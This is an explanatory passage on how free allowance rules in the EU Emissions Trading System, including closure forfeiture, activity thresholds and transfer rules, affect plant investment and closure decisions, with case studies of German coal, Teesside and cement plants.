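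Free allocation can favour gas over coal. *Price and welfare effects of emission quota allocation* (Golombek, Kittelsen and Rosendahl, 2011) uses a large model of the Western European energy market with total emissions fixed. In the model, when power stations received allowances in proportion to their output, they generated substantially more electricity from gas than under auctioning or grandfathering, partly at the expense of coal and renewables.

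### The German coal boom

German companies were building ten coal-fired power stations in 2009, with a total capacity of 11.3 gigawatts, according to *Germany's dash for coal* (Pahle, 2010). Coal made up around 80% of the fossil-fuel capacity then under construction. From 2001 to 2008, by contrast, companies completed 7.4 gigawatts of fossil-fuel capacity, of which 5.5 gigawatts ran on gas.

The boom fits the prediction that fuel-specific awards favour coal, but there were other reasons to expect it. Pahle identified six main ones:

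- Germany needed to replace its nuclear stations.
- The power industry was entering a new investment cycle.
- Coal had better long-term prospects than gas, both economically and technically.
- Investors underestimated the future growth of renewables.
- Politicians openly supported coal.
- Public protest failed to stop new projects.

Free allowances are not on this list, although he considered the allocation rules important. Political support for coal may account for some of the rules' influence. His qualitative case study could identify plausible causes but not measure how much each contributed.

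Pahle, Fan and Schill (2011) put more emphasis on free allowances. In *How Emission Certificate Allocations Distort Fossil Investments*, they described it as widely accepted that windfall profits from free allocation had played an important role in the boom. They also noted that earlier attempts to measure the effect on investment relied on rough calculations and stylised models, which suggests that the consensus formed before there was much quantitative evidence for it.

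The timing is consistent with the awards having had an effect. Coal-fired stations take years to build, so companies probably committed to many of those under construction in 2009 while the Phase I rules still applied or the Phase II rules were under negotiation. But in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's model, investors built 32 gigawatts of coal without any awards, more than half of all new capacity. A coal boom was likely in any case. The awards probably made it larger, but estimates of how much larger come from models, since nobody can observe what German companies would have built without them.

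### Protection against production moving abroad

In industries that compete with foreign producers, extra domestic capacity may reduce emissions abroad, a benefit that the power-sector studies leave out. If a carbon price makes European cement more expensive, customers may buy cement from countries with no carbon price. Production and emissions then move abroad, which economists call carbon leakage. A new European plant that replaces imports avoids the emissions from making that cement abroad.

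Meunier, Ponssard and Quirion (2014), in *Carbon Leakage and Capacity-Based Allocations*, asked when this justifies giving allowances for capacity. They assumed that the government could not put a carbon price on imports. In that case, it should subsidise each unit of home production by

carbon price × foreign emissions per unit × foreign output displaced per unit of home output

If demand is predictable, this subsidy is enough without a subsidy for capacity. The government can pay it by giving plants free allowances in proportion to their output. The drawback, as with ex post adjustment, is that the product becomes cheaper, so customers have less reason to cut their use of it.

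Unpredictable demand can change which subsidy is best. In a construction boom, European cement plants run at full capacity and imports meet the remaining demand, so a new plant displaces imports. In a slump there may be no imports to displace, and a subsidy on output only encourages people to use more cement. A subsidy on capacity can be better targeted, because extra capacity raises output in a boom but has no effect when plants are already partly idle. If demand varies enough, the best policy combines a smaller subsidy on output with one on capacity.

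This is an argument for the EU's approach in Phase III, which gave new factories allowances according to their capacity. But Meunier and colleagues found that it did not hold for the European cement industry as a whole. Using data from 2007–2009, they calculated that imports would arrive in both good and bad years and that new plants would always run at full capacity, so the best subsidy on capacity was zero.

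In the paper's model, the best subsidy on output was 0.284 allowances per tonne of clinker, the material used to make cement. At €20 an allowance, that is worth €5.70. The EU was giving new plants 0.766 allowances per tonne of expected output, which the paper valued at about €15 per tonne of capacity, a third of the yearly investment cost of €45. A charge on the carbon content of imports, like the EU's later border levy, did better in the model than any form of free allocation.

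The defence hardly applies to power stations, because nearly all of a European power station's competitors are also in the EU ETS. It may be stronger for cement plants in coastal countries such as Spain, which have had extreme swings in construction and can easily import cement by sea. Using figures chosen to represent such a country, Meunier and colleagues found that a mix of output and capacity subsidies could be best. Separate rules for coastal countries would be hard to reconcile with the common rules for 2013 onwards, which the EU adopted out of concern that national differences were distorting competition between its members.

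## Closure rules: losing allowances by shutting down

An owner who shuts a plant loses its free allowances, so closure rules subsidize keeping plants open, much as awards to new plants subsidize building them. These rules covered far more plants than ever drew on a new entrant reserve, because almost every existing installation had a free allocation to lose.

### What the owner of a closed plant lost

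Governments issued each installation's allowances in yearly instalments. An owner who closed a plant kept the instalments already issued, and the closure rule determined what happened to the rest.

In Germany the instalments stopped the year after closure. The German plan described any further allowances as a "closure bonus" that the government had to avoid, and it treated a plant as closed once its emissions fell below 10% of their average in the base years. In Finland and Spain, a plant that closed lost its emissions permit, and with it all later allowances. Neither country had a transfer rule for replacement plants, unlike Germany, Italy, Austria and Poland.

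Only Sweden and the Netherlands let owners keep their allowances after closing a plant, and only until the end of the trading period. Suppose a company closed one factory in Finland and an identical one in Sweden at the end of 2005. It would still receive allowances for the Swedish factory in 2006 and 2007, but none for the Finnish one. It could not count on Phase II allowances for either, because governments would draw up new lists for that period. Åhman and colleagues therefore thought the difference between the two approaches might be small in practice. Neuhoff and colleagues found it hard to imagine a government deciding in 2011 to give allowances to a power station that had closed in 2003. Any system that, unlike the American sulphur dioxide programme, allocates allowances one period at a time probably has a closure rule in effect, even if it is unwritten.

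The Commission accepted closure rules even though it prohibited ex post adjustment. Åhman and colleagues found the distinction vague, since closing a plant is the extreme case of cutting its output.

### Ellerman's closure condition

The owner of an existing plant has already paid to build it, so the construction cost no longer affects the decision to close. What matters is whether the plant will cover its running costs over the next few years. In the notation of the earlier profit equations, with every quantity summed over those years, the owner keeps the plant open if the expected product price p is at least

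C/q with no carbon price

C/q + vr with a carbon price, if the owner keeps the allowances after closing

C/q + v(r − a/q) with a carbon price, if the owner forfeits the allowances by closing

Here C/q is the running cost per unit of output, v the allowance price, r the emissions per unit and a the number of allowances at stake. Ellerman's condition uses marginal cost instead of C/q, which is equivalent when every unit costs the same to produce.

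In the second case, the carbon price raises the threshold for staying open, and the dirtiest plants close first. In the third case, the term a/q lowers the threshold again, because the owner gets the free allowances by keeping the plant open.

The coal-fired station from the first section spends €25 on fuel and emits one tonne per megawatt-hour, with no other running costs. Allowances trade at €20. Without a carbon price, the owner keeps the station open as long as electricity sells for at least €25. With a carbon price, if the owner can keep the allowances after closing the station, that minimum price rises to €45.

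Now suppose the station receives 2 million free allowances a year, based on past output of 2 million megawatt-hours, and would lose them if it closed. If it still generates that much, the allowances exactly offset the carbon cost and the threshold is €25 again. If its output has fallen to 1 million megawatt-hours and the government has not reduced the allocation, the threshold drops to €5. At that price the station earns €5 million a year from electricity and uses €45 million worth of fuel and allowances, but the free allocation is worth €40 million, so the owner breaks even.

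The last case is the most perverse. Without any climate policy, the owner would have closed the station once the electricity price fell below €25, but a carbon price combined with a closure rule keeps it open at prices far below that. This happens whenever a plant's allocation exceeds its emissions, which makes the term in brackets negative. Ellerman expected the distortion to be strong for ageing plants, because their output tends to decline while their allocation stays the same.

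Such surpluses were common in Phase II. Marchioro, in *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*, found that the ratio of free allowances to emissions at French plants averaged well above one in 2008–2012. Governments had based allocations partly on forecasts of growth, but the financial crisis cut industrial production.

The closure condition determines whether a plant stays open but not how much it produces. Once the owner decides to keep the coal station open, the allocation is again a fixed sum, and each extra megawatt-hour still costs €45 in fuel and allowances. At an electricity price of €5 per megawatt-hour, the owner would want to run the station as little as possible. If the rule required only a tenth of past output, the owner could generate 200,000 megawatt-hours at a loss of €8 million and keep allowances worth €40 million.

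Åhman and colleagues called forfeiture a subsidy to production and expected it to cause too much output. That is accurate for plants that have to keep producing to count as open. Where a token amount of output is enough, forfeiture is closer to a subsidy for keeping capacity in place, as Ellerman's analysis implies.

### Four power plants compared

Closure rules also affect which plants close. Åhman and colleagues illustrated this with two existing power plants and two possible new ones, using average figures for American plants converted into euros. Each plant generates 2.85 million megawatt-hours a year, and allowances cost €18 each.

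The first column of figures below shows the full cost of each plant, including the allowances it uses and, for new plants, construction. The other columns show the cost to the company under different rules. The last column applies a uniform €7 per megawatt-hour to the same figures.

| Plant | Full cost (€ per MWh) | Forfeiture, no awards | Forfeiture, awards matching emissions | Forfeiture, equal awards to new plants | Equal forfeits and awards for all |
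|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing coal | 48 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 41 |
| Existing gas | 42 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 35 |
| New gas | 46 | 46 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| New wind | 41 | 41 | 41 | 34 | 34 |

Of the four plants, coal has the highest full cost and wind the lowest. A company comparing them will close the coal plant first if it keeps its allowances whatever it does.

Forfeiture reverses the ranking. The coal plant receives allowances worth about €58 million a year, or €20 per megawatt-hour, which the company loses if it closes the plant. The gas plant emits less than half as much, so closing it would cost the company only €10 per megawatt-hour. The allocation protects the coal plant most because it emits the most, and coal now looks cheaper than gas, at €28 against €32, and cheaper than either new plant.

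Awards to new plants only partly correct this. If the award matches a plant's expected emissions, the new gas plant receives €7 per megawatt-hour and wind receives nothing. New gas then looks cheaper than wind, but the coal plant still has the lowest cost. If the government gives wind the same €7, wind's cost falls to €34 and it becomes the cheapest new plant again. Coal remains cheapest overall, because closing it forfeits €20 while building wind gains only €7.

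The original ranking returns only if the forfeit and the award have the same value per megawatt-hour for every plant, as in the last column. Åhman and colleagues suggested that governments could achieve this by using a single benchmark for all technologies, both for the allowances that new plants receive and for those that closing plants lose. That would have required giving allowances to wind farms, which EU rules did not permit. The single benchmark would also have lowered the apparent cost of every plant by the same amount, so companies would have chosen the right plants but kept too many of them.

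### Simulated closures in Britain and America

Neuhoff and colleagues simulated British power stations to test how many closures such a rule might prevent. A station that closed received no allowances from the next trading period onwards. Coal-fired stations started with 2,840 allowances a year for each megawatt of capacity and combined-cycle gas stations with 1,893, and both amounts fell steadily to zero by 2028. At the assumed allowance price of €20, closing a 500-megawatt coal station would have lost its owner €28.4 million a year at the initial rate.

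Under auctioning, owners retired 7.1 gigawatts of capacity by 2015 and 14.2 gigawatts by 2022. With the closure rule, they retired 2.5 and 7.2 gigawatts by the same dates. The rule therefore prevented almost two-thirds of the retirements by 2015 and about half by 2022. With no carbon price, owners retired only 0.4 gigawatts for economic reasons, so the rule cancelled much, but not all, of the carbon price's effect on old stations.

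Emissions hardly changed and electricity prices were slightly lower, probably because the allocation rewarded stations for staying open rather than for generating. An old coal station kept open by the rule still paid the full carbon price for each tonne it emitted, so it ran mainly when electricity was expensive.

This makes the rule look less harmful to the climate than the number of surviving stations would suggest, but the result comes from a single set of assumptions. Neuhoff and colleagues warned that small changes in the inputs could change it drastically. In principle, keeping old stations open also delays investment in cleaner ones, which raises emissions and electricity prices later.

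Dardati (2016), in *Pollution Permit Systems and Firm Dynamics*, used a model fitted to American power plants in the sulphur dioxide programme to compare the American rules with the usual European ones, under which plants forfeit their allowances when they close and new plants receive allowances. In the model, plants stayed open 3.6 years longer on average under the European rules, and more of the surviving plants were dirty and unproductive.

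Her working paper, *Pollution Permit Systems and Firm Dynamics* (2013), models a plant owner who can each year keep an old boiler, replace it with a cleaner one, or close the plant for its scrap value. In the European version, owners lose the old boiler's allowances whether they replace it or close the plant, so the rules delay modernisation as well as closure. Compared with the American rules, exits were 7% lower, electricity was 1.5% cheaper, allowances were 7.6% more expensive and output was 0.5% higher. Because the cap fixed total emissions, the higher output meant slightly lower emissions per unit of electricity, even with more dirty plants in the market.

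Whether closures are delayed is more certain than how long the delay lasts. In the working paper, the average age of a boiler at closure rose by only 1.4%, or about a year at most, since no boiler in the data was older than 75. This is not strictly comparable with the figure for plants, because a plant can outlive several boilers, but the two suggest very different effect sizes.

Both versions also compare whole packages of rules. Awards to new plants attract competitors that push old plants out, so the net figures may understate the effect of forfeiture alone.

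### Exits from the European registry

Verde, Graf and Jong (2019), in *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS*, looked for indirect evidence in the timing of closures, because nobody can observe when a European factory would have closed under a different rule. If owners keep factories open to collect allowances, they should tend to wait until the end of a trading period to close them.

If a factory receives 50,000 allowances a year throughout Phase II and the price is €15, an owner who closes it at the end of 2009 gives up the allowances for 2010, 2011 and 2012, worth €2.25 million. Waiting until the end of 2012 to close it would mean giving up only the Phase III allowances, which are uncertain and may be worth less. So the factory may be worth keeping open until then even if it loses a little money each year.

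Verde and colleagues used registry records of each installation's allowances and verified emissions for 2005–2013. They found that exits were fairly frequent, especially in manufacturing sectors with small installations, and were concentrated in 2007 and 2012, the final years of Phases I and II.

To see whether other factors could explain this pattern, they estimated a discrete-time hazard model, which gives the probability that an installation still in the system in a given year will leave during that year. The model used data on the installation, the firm that owned it and the wider economy. They concluded that closure rules had most likely delayed exits, particularly in Phase II. An earlier version covering only industry, *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS industrial sector* (Verde, Graf and colleagues, 2016), found that the probability of exit was significantly higher in the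 final year of each phase.

The evidence supports the predicted direction of the effect, but it comes mainly from factories, many of them small, so it does not directly test the models of large power stations. Bunching of closures at the end of a phase also shows only the delays that end then. The 2012 peak includes owners who waited for the end of Phase II, a delay of less than five years, but not those who stayed open into Phase III to collect more allowances.

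#### Could the recession explain the pattern?

The financial crisis does not explain the timing of plant closures well. According to *Assessing the factors behind CO2 emissions changes* (2013), emissions in the EU ETS fell by 11.4% in 2009. If the collapse in demand had determined when plants closed, exits should have peaked in 2009 or 2010, but the 2007 peak came before the worst of the crisis. The euro area was in recession again in 2012, which may have contributed to the second peak and is one reason Verde and colleagues included economic conditions in their model.

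The recession may also have strengthened the closure rule's effect. Output fell, but Phase II allocations mostly stayed the same, so many plants had the surplus that makes Ellerman's condition perverse. Some owners who would otherwise have closed their plants in 2009 had a reason to keep them open until 2012.

The 2007 peak is harder to attribute to the closure rule. Firms could not carry Phase I allowances into Phase II, and by 2007 a surplus had pushed their price almost to zero. An owner therefore gained very little by staying open to receive the last of them. Closing in 2007 also meant giving up a possible claim to five years of Phase II allowances. Phase II allowances remained valid in Phase III and kept more of their value, which fits the stronger result for Phase II.

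#### Stricter allocation after 2012

Some owners may have left in 2012 because they expected Phase III to be more expensive. From April 2011 they knew that product benchmarks would replace the national rules in 2013 and that inefficient plants would receive fewer free allowances.

Marchioro studied the effect of this change on 517 French industrial plants that were still operating when it took effect. By 2020, 77 of them had left the system. The risk of leaving was at least 50% higher among plants whose free allocation had fallen by more than the median for their activity.

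Marchioro attributed the exits to the higher compliance costs of inefficient plants, which use more allowances for the same output. Forfeiture could also link smaller allocations to exits, because under a closure rule a smaller allocation leaves the owner with less to lose by closing. If owners could keep their allowances after closing, the size of the allocation should not affect the decision. To distinguish these explanations, Marchioro separated each cut into the removal of an earlier surplus and a penalty for emitting more than the benchmark. Only the penalty helped to explain exits, whereas removing the surplus should also have mattered if the loss of a subsidy had caused the closures.

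Her sample excludes plants that closed before 2013, so her results do not directly explain the 2012 peak. The two explanations are also compatible, because an owner who expects a smaller allocation in the next phase has a particularly good reason to collect all of the current one before closing.

#### What counts as an exit

Registry records do not always show whether a factory closed or left the system for another reason. Verde and colleagues judged that they could systematically identify genuine exits but not genuine entries. Raude, Mazzarano and Borghesi (2024), in *EU ETS Installation Entries and Exits*, extended Verde and colleagues' method to 2022 and described several difficulties.

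An installation can leave the trading system while still producing if its capacity falls below the threshold for inclusion. Governments reported 219 exits in 2022, 133 of them by installations whose capacity had fallen below 20 megawatts of heat input. The move from national registries to a single European one in 2013 also created duplicate accounts, some of which are still open.

Raude and colleagues appear to date an exit by the first year without activity, so their peaks come a year later than those of Verde and colleagues. They counted 316 exits in 2008, between 158 and 270 in each of the next four years, 1,178 in 2013 and 280 in 2014.

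They count 1,922 exits in 2021, the first year of Phase IV, but 1,012 of these were British installations that left because of Brexit. Governments reported only 199 closures that year, compared with the remaining 910 exits. Much of the apparent peak at the start of Phase IV must therefore come from record-keeping or differences in definition. The same could be true of part of the 2013 peak, although Verde and colleagues had tried to exclude such exits from their own data.

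Sweden and the Netherlands can help separate the explanations, because owners there could close a plant mid-phase and keep the rest of that phase's allowances. If forfeiture caused the bunching, exits in those two countries should be spread more evenly than elsewhere, whereas record-keeping and recession would produce peaks there too.

### The case for forfeiture

Economists generally oppose closure rules, yet nearly every European government adopted one. The most intuitive reason is that it seems wrong to keep giving allowances to the owner of a closed plant. Åhman and colleagues reported that critics spoke of "anyway credits", meaning allowances for plants that would have closed even without emissions trading. Critics had made a similar complaint about the Kyoto Protocol, which gave some countries generous emission limits after their economies had shrunk in the 1990s.

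The objection is reasonable on grounds of fairness. Free allowances were supposed to compensate owners for investments that emissions trading had made less valuable, and an owner who was about to close a plant anyway had lost little. But a government usually cannot tell which closures would have happened anyway. If it withdraws allowances from all closed plants, it also penalises owners who close because of the carbon price, which is what emissions trading is meant to encourage. A limit on how long any plant receives free allowances, such as the ten-year rule, would address much of the concern about fairness while weakening the incentive to stay open. Auctioning would remove the problem altogether.

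The German government also argued that giving allowances to closed plants would needlessly leave fewer for operating plants. But owning allowances is different from using them. The owner of a closed plant will normally sell the allowances to someone who needs them, so the allocation changes only who receives the money.

A better version of the argument is that the government can reuse the allowances it recovers. It can put them into the new entrant reserve, as Germany did, or use them to compensate firms and reward particular behaviour. If owners kept their allocations forever, the owners of closed plants could eventually hold all of them. Trading would still work, but the government would have nothing left to distribute. This is a reason to make free allocations expire, but not to tie their expiry to closure.

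Jobs and tax revenue probably mattered more to governments than either of these arguments. A government that lets owners keep their allowances after a closure makes it easier for them to close plants in its own country. If a company had to close one of two identical factories in 2005, one in Finland and one in Sweden, it would do better to close the Swedish one, because only Sweden would let it keep the allowances for 2006 and 2007. Each government therefore has an incentive to make closure at least as costly as its neighbours do, even if they would all be better off not competing in this way.

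The argument is sound for a single country, but incomplete, because the subsidy depends on the plant's allocation rather than on how many people work there. The coal plant in the four-plant example receives €58 million a year however many people it employs. If the rule requires only minimal operation, the owner can cut most of the jobs and still collect the allowances. A government that wants to protect employment could pay for jobs directly, which would make the cost visible.

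Some opponents also object to forfeiture on property grounds. They argue that if the authorities can withdraw allowances, owners will doubt what they hold and confidence in the market will fall. This objection seems weaker than the one based on incentives. A rule known in advance does not make ownership uncertain, and sulphur dioxide allowances have traded actively even though under American law they are not property.

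The strongest economic defence of closure rules applies to industries that compete with foreign producers. Without a closure rule, a company could shut a European cement works, sell its free allowances and supply the same customers from a plant in a country with no carbon price. European emissions would stay at the cap, foreign emissions would rise, and the company would keep the compensation. Taking away the allowances makes this less profitable. This defence hardly applies to power stations, and the same is true when it is used to justify awards to new plants.

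Even for cement or steel, the rule keeps plants open more reliably than it maintains their production, because an owner can run a European plant at low output and import the rest. The output-based allowances and import charge that Meunier and colleagues studied would discourage this more directly.

CE Delft's *Delaying the phase out of free EU ETS allowances* (2026) questions free allocation itself as a form of protection, describing it as an untargeted subsidy with limited climate benefits. It estimates that delaying the removal of free allowances from industries under the border levy could cost EU governments up to €90 billion in revenue over 2026–2040, and predicts little effect on emissions or the incentive to decarbonise.

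Once free allowances are phased out, owners will have none to lose by closing a plant. Any delay in the phase-out would therefore prolong the incentive to keep old plants open.

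## Partial closure: when a plant is idle but not shut

A factory can cut production a long way without closing. It may run one kiln out of three, or stop for a winter and keep enough staff to restart. A closure rule therefore has to set the level of production below which the owner starts to lose free allowances. A partial closure is a fall in production large enough that a plant loses some of its free allowances while it still counts as open. Wherever this threshold is set, owners near it have a reason to produce just enough to reach it or stay above it.

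### Germany's two lines

Besides setting a 10% threshold for closure, Germany in Phase I reduced the allocation of any plant whose emissions fell below 60% of their base-year average. Åhman and colleagues reported that this reduction matched the fall in the plant's use of its capacity.

Suppose a plant emitted 1 million tonnes a year in the base years, receives 1 million allowances, and always burns the same fuel, so its emissions follow its output. If it emits 610,000 tonnes, it keeps the whole allocation and has 390,000 allowances to spare, but if it emits 590,000 tonnes, it receives only 590,000 and has none to spare. At €20 an allowance, the owner gains €7.8 million by staying above the line. The 10% line matters much less, because a plant close to it has already lost about nine-tenths of its allocation.

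Both tests used emissions to judge whether a plant was still working, but emissions also fall when a plant switches to cleaner fuel. The EU ETS counts biomass such as wood as having zero emissions. A heating plant that replaced all its coal with wood would drop below 10% and count as closed, even if it supplied as much heat as before.

Åhman and colleagues warned that the German tests, if applied strictly, would penalise such a switch. A partial switch was in principle safer, because changing fuel does not alter how much of its capacity a plant uses. But if the authorities inferred capacity use from emissions, an owner who replaced half the coal would lose half the allowances, which the owner would otherwise have sold to help pay for the switch.

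### The Teesside steelworks

Britain had no equivalent of the 60% threshold in Phase II. A site lost its later allocations only if it stopped every activity that the EU ETS covered.

This became controversial in December 2009, when the steelmaker Corus, part of India's Tata group, decided to mothball most of its Teesside plant in north-east England. Mothballing means stopping production but keeping the equipment able to restart. According to Corus' *Broken contract leads to mothball of Teesside plant* (2009), the blast furnace, the steelmaking plant and one set of coke ovens would stop, and about 1,700 jobs would be lost. Another set of coke ovens and some generating capacity would stay open.

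The site was due to receive 7 million free allowances for 2010, worth about €100 million. Szabo reported in *Closed UK steel plant to get 2010 CO2 permits* that the energy ministry first said the government could auction them. Two days later the ministry said Corus would probably keep them, because activities covered by the EU ETS were continuing at the site.

The UK *Government's response to the North East Regional Committee's Second Report* (April 2010) confirmed that Corus had received its full allocation of allowances. These were now the company's property, and ministers could not control how it used them. Corus would receive none in later years if it stopped all the covered activities, but it planned to keep the coke ovens and generators running.

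EU Referendum (2009), a Eurosceptic blog, argued that idling an efficient plant made no obvious commercial sense and put the windfall at up to £1.2 billion. UK Parliament's *Reopen Teesside Cast Products as soon as possible, MPs tell Corus* (2010) reported that a regional committee of MPs wanted any profit from selling the allowances to go to the workforce and the local economy.

Corus gave a different reason when it announced the mothballing. Four international buyers had broken a 2004 agreement to take about 80% of the plant's production for ten years. Keeping the plant open since then had cost Corus about £130 million. The company's statement did not mention allowances.

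The £1.2 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the allocation. At the price Reuters used, the allowances for 2010–2012 were worth about €300 million in total, and Corus needed some of them for the activities that continued. The plant had also lost its main customers, which gave Corus a commercial reason to stop. Still, idling was more attractive because Corus could keep the allowances after stopping the furnace.

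In the benchmark case, that is how a fixed allocation should work. The British rule instead distorted the decision whether to close the rest of the site. Corus would have lost its whole allocation if it had closed the remaining coke ovens and generators. It may have had other good reasons to keep them open, but the rule could have made doing so worthwhile even at a loss of up to €100 million a year.

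Teesside was an extreme example of a common surplus. Sandbag (2011), a campaign group, calculated that Europe's iron and steel sector received 70 million more allowances than it needed in 2010, before accounting for the waste gases that steelworks transfer to other plants.

### The Phase III thresholds

From 2013, a common European test based on production replaced the national tests. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 April 2011 determining transitional Union-wide rules* (2011) required governments to compare each year's activity with a historical level. For an existing plant, that level was usually its median yearly output in 2005–2008 or in 2009–2010, whichever was higher.

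Governments applied the test to individual sub-installations, meaning parts of the plant with their own benchmarks. It covered only those that accounted for at least 30% of the plant's free allowances or for more than 50,000 allowances.

*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the rule with a cement plant whose historical output was 1 million tonnes of clinker a year. At the 2013 benchmark and an allowance price of €8, the plant would receive the following.

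| Output as share of historical level | Share of allocation kept | Allowances the next year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 100% | 722,000 | €5.8 million |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | 50% | 361,000 | €2.9 million |
| More than 10%, up to 25% | 25% | 181,000 | €1.4 million |
| 10% or less | None | 0 | €0 |

If the plant makes 499,000 tonnes of clinker, it receives 361,000 allowances for the next year. If it makes 501,000 tonnes, it receives twice as many, so the last 2,000 tonnes bring the owner extra allowances worth €2.9 million.

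An owner further from the threshold could gain too. Suppose the plant would normally make 400,000 tonnes of clinker. Making another 100,000 tonnes would emit about 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and use up allowances worth €640,000, leaving a gain of about €2.25 million. The extra clinker is worth making even if the owner loses €22 on every tonne before carbon costs. That is slightly more than the cost of shipping a tonne of clinker from Alexandria to Rotterdam, which the consultancy McKinsey estimated at about €20.

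Under a separate test, a plant that had stopped completely counted as closed if its permits had lapsed, if it could no longer operate, or if its owner could not show that it would restart within six months. After events such as a natural disaster or a war, governments could extend this limit to 18 months. The limit did not apply to plants on standby if they had their permits, received regular maintenance and could restart without physical changes. As the decision was worded, however, standby status did not protect a plant's allowances, because a plant that produced nothing for a year was also below the 10% threshold. But it did allow the plant to regain its full allocation the year after its output rose above 50%.

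The Teesside works came under these rules in 2015, when its new Thai owner, SSI, planned to mothball it again. Garside wrote in the news service Carbon Pulse that any cut would take effect only the following year. He estimated that SSI would have about 1.2 million surplus allowances from the last months of 2015, worth €9.5 million. This was far less than the €100 million at stake in 2010, partly because allowances had become cheaper.

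### How cement companies responded

A plant's output in 2012 determined its allowances for 2013, so 2012 was the first year in which the thresholds gave owners a reason to change production. Branger and colleagues looked for such changes at 246 clinker plants. Cement suited the study because demand had collapsed in several countries, which left many plants near the thresholds. Clinker is also so uniform that a plant's output can be estimated from its published emissions.

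They estimated what each plant would have produced without the thresholds, using a statistical model based on earlier changes in plant output. The model included national cement consumption and GDP, along with each plant's size, carbon intensity and coastal or inland location. They ran 10,000 simulations to find the range of likely results. They also separated the countries where cement consumption in 2011–2012 averaged less than 70% of its 2007 level, including Spain, Greece, Italy, Ireland and Portugal.

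In these low-demand countries, the thresholds should have reduced the allocations of 50 of the 117 plants, but only 20 plants received less. Many plants were operating just above the 25% and 50% thresholds, a pattern that did not appear in the simulated output. One Spanish company had three plants, with emissions in 2011 at 42%, 57% and 68% of their historical levels. In 2012 they were at 50%, 46% and 56%, which was enough for all three to clear the 50% output threshold. Company executives confirmed in interviews that firms shifted production between plants to clear the thresholds.

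Branger and colleagues estimated that, across all 246 plants, the thresholds led to 6.4 million tonnes of extra clinker (95% interval: 2.3 to 10.2 million), or 5% of EU output. They estimated that the thresholds raised production by 28% in Spain and 56% in Greece, but found no clear effect in countries where demand had held up better.

The extra clinker added 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the industry's emissions. The European cap did not rise, so these emissions used up allowances that other firms could have bought or saved for later.

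Owners raised production and so recovered about 70% of the free allowances that the thresholds were meant to withhold. The plants would have received 144.5 million allowances without the thresholds, and 123.2 million with them if no owner had changed production. They actually received 138.1 million. After covering the additional emissions, owners gained 9.0 million allowances, worth about €71 million at the prices they expected in 2012. Any losses on selling the extra clinker would reduce that gain.

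Some of the clinker went abroad. The low-demand countries' net clinker exports rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, with much of it going to Africa and Latin America. Branger and colleagues attributed only 1.6 million tonnes of these exports to the thresholds, and another 1.7 million tonnes left as an ingredient of exported cement. They attributed the remaining 3.9 million tonnes to a higher share of clinker in cement, where it replaced cheaper and cleaner materials such as slag. They calculated that figure by subtracting exports, so it would include any clinker that companies stockpiled.

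These totals depend on the simulated output and on the assumption that the thresholds did not affect the price or consumption of cement. The clustering of plants is stronger evidence, because a general error in the forecast could make the totals too high or too low but would not place so many plants just above 25% and 50%.

Branger and colleagues recommended replacing the thresholds for cement with an allocation proportional to output, which would have reduced the plants' free allowances to 98.2 million. They also considered adding more steps, for example at 60% and 70%. Each step would be smaller, but more plants would be close enough to a step to find extra production worthwhile.

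### Phase IV and its 15% threshold

The EU moved much closer to output-based allocation in 2021, when it replaced the thresholds with a 15% rule. Once a sub-installation's two-year average output has changed by 15%, the authorities adjust its allocation in line with the change.

At the 2013 rates, the cement plant in the earlier example would keep all 722,000 allowances if its output averaged 860,000 tonnes, but would lose 16% of them, or about 116,000, if it averaged 840,000 tonnes. That step is less than a third the size of the old step at 50%. However, plants operate in this range in ordinary years, so more owners may be close to the new step.

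Ex post adjustment weakens the incentive to produce and use less, but the EU accepted this drawback in exchange for smaller steps. Branger and colleagues acknowledged the drawback and suggested that a charge on the consumption of cement products might restore the incentive.

An activity test can also repeat the German mistake of treating a cleaner plant as a shrinking one. Some allocations depend on the heat or fuel a plant uses, and both fall when it becomes more efficient. Under the British version of the rules, in Better Regulation's *Article 6 Other changes in the operation of the installation*, the allocation stays the same if the operator shows that the decline came from an energy efficiency improvement of more than 15% and not from lower production.

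### Plants that stop under the two-year average

Averaging output over two years delays the cut in a plant's allocation after it stops. Suppose a factory runs at full output until the end of 2022 and then stands idle. It receives its full allocation for 2023, which is based on output in 2021 and 2022. It receives half for 2024, because the average then covers one full year and one idle year, and nothing for 2025. Under the Phase III thresholds, it would have received nothing for 2024.

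The factory gets the extra half-year's worth of allowances only if it doesn't count as closed. Under European Commission rules for Phase IV, a sub-installation reported as having ceased operations receives no allowances from the following year. An owner can therefore gain by presenting a permanent stop as a temporary one. DEHSt, the German emissions trading authority, requires operators to report a cessation immediately and supply substantial evidence.

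The UK kept similar allocation rules when it left the EU ETS and set up its own trading system in 2021. Government guidance dates a cessation from the last day the plant carried out a regulated activity. Operators must report when all regulated activities have stopped, even if they expect to restart.

Companies still made windfalls from plants that had stopped. Unearthed's *Carbon freebies* (2023) reported that one company had made £32 million on the carbon market after closing a factory, with the loss of hundreds of jobs. A Labour MP called on the government to close the loophole.

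The next dispute again involved Tata. According to Democracy for Sale's *Tata Steel closure leaves 2,800 jobless*, the company's British steel business received almost 5 million free allowances in 2024, worth almost £200 million, to cover emissions at its Port Talbot works, which was about to cut 2,800 jobs. Because the allocation was based on the previous two years, the research firm Veyt expected Tata to receive more allowances than it needed, and the rules allowed it to sell the surplus. The government was reviewing those rules at the time.

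A government could prevent such windfalls by taking back the allowances for the months after a plant stops producing, but this would give owners more reason to keep an unprofitable furnace running.

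## Transfer rules, the ten-year rule and common European rules

Several governments weakened the incentive to keep old plants open with a transfer rule, which let an owner move a closed plant's allowances to its replacement. Åhman and colleagues instead proposed a ten-year delay between a plant's activity and the allocation based on it. In 2013 the EU replaced the national rules with common ones, which stopped governments from competing to offer better terms, but owners still forfeited a plant's allowances when they closed it.

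### The German transfer rule

The Bundestag (2004) wrote a transfer rule into the German law on Phase I allocation. An owner who closed a plant could claim its allowances for a new one if the new plant was in Germany and made a comparable product.

By law, the new plant had to start up within three months of the closure. An owner who could show that technical or other circumstances made this impossible had up to two years, but received no allowances for the gap. The new plant could also open first, up to two years before the old one closed. Ellerman incorrectly gave the deadline as 18 months before or after the closure.

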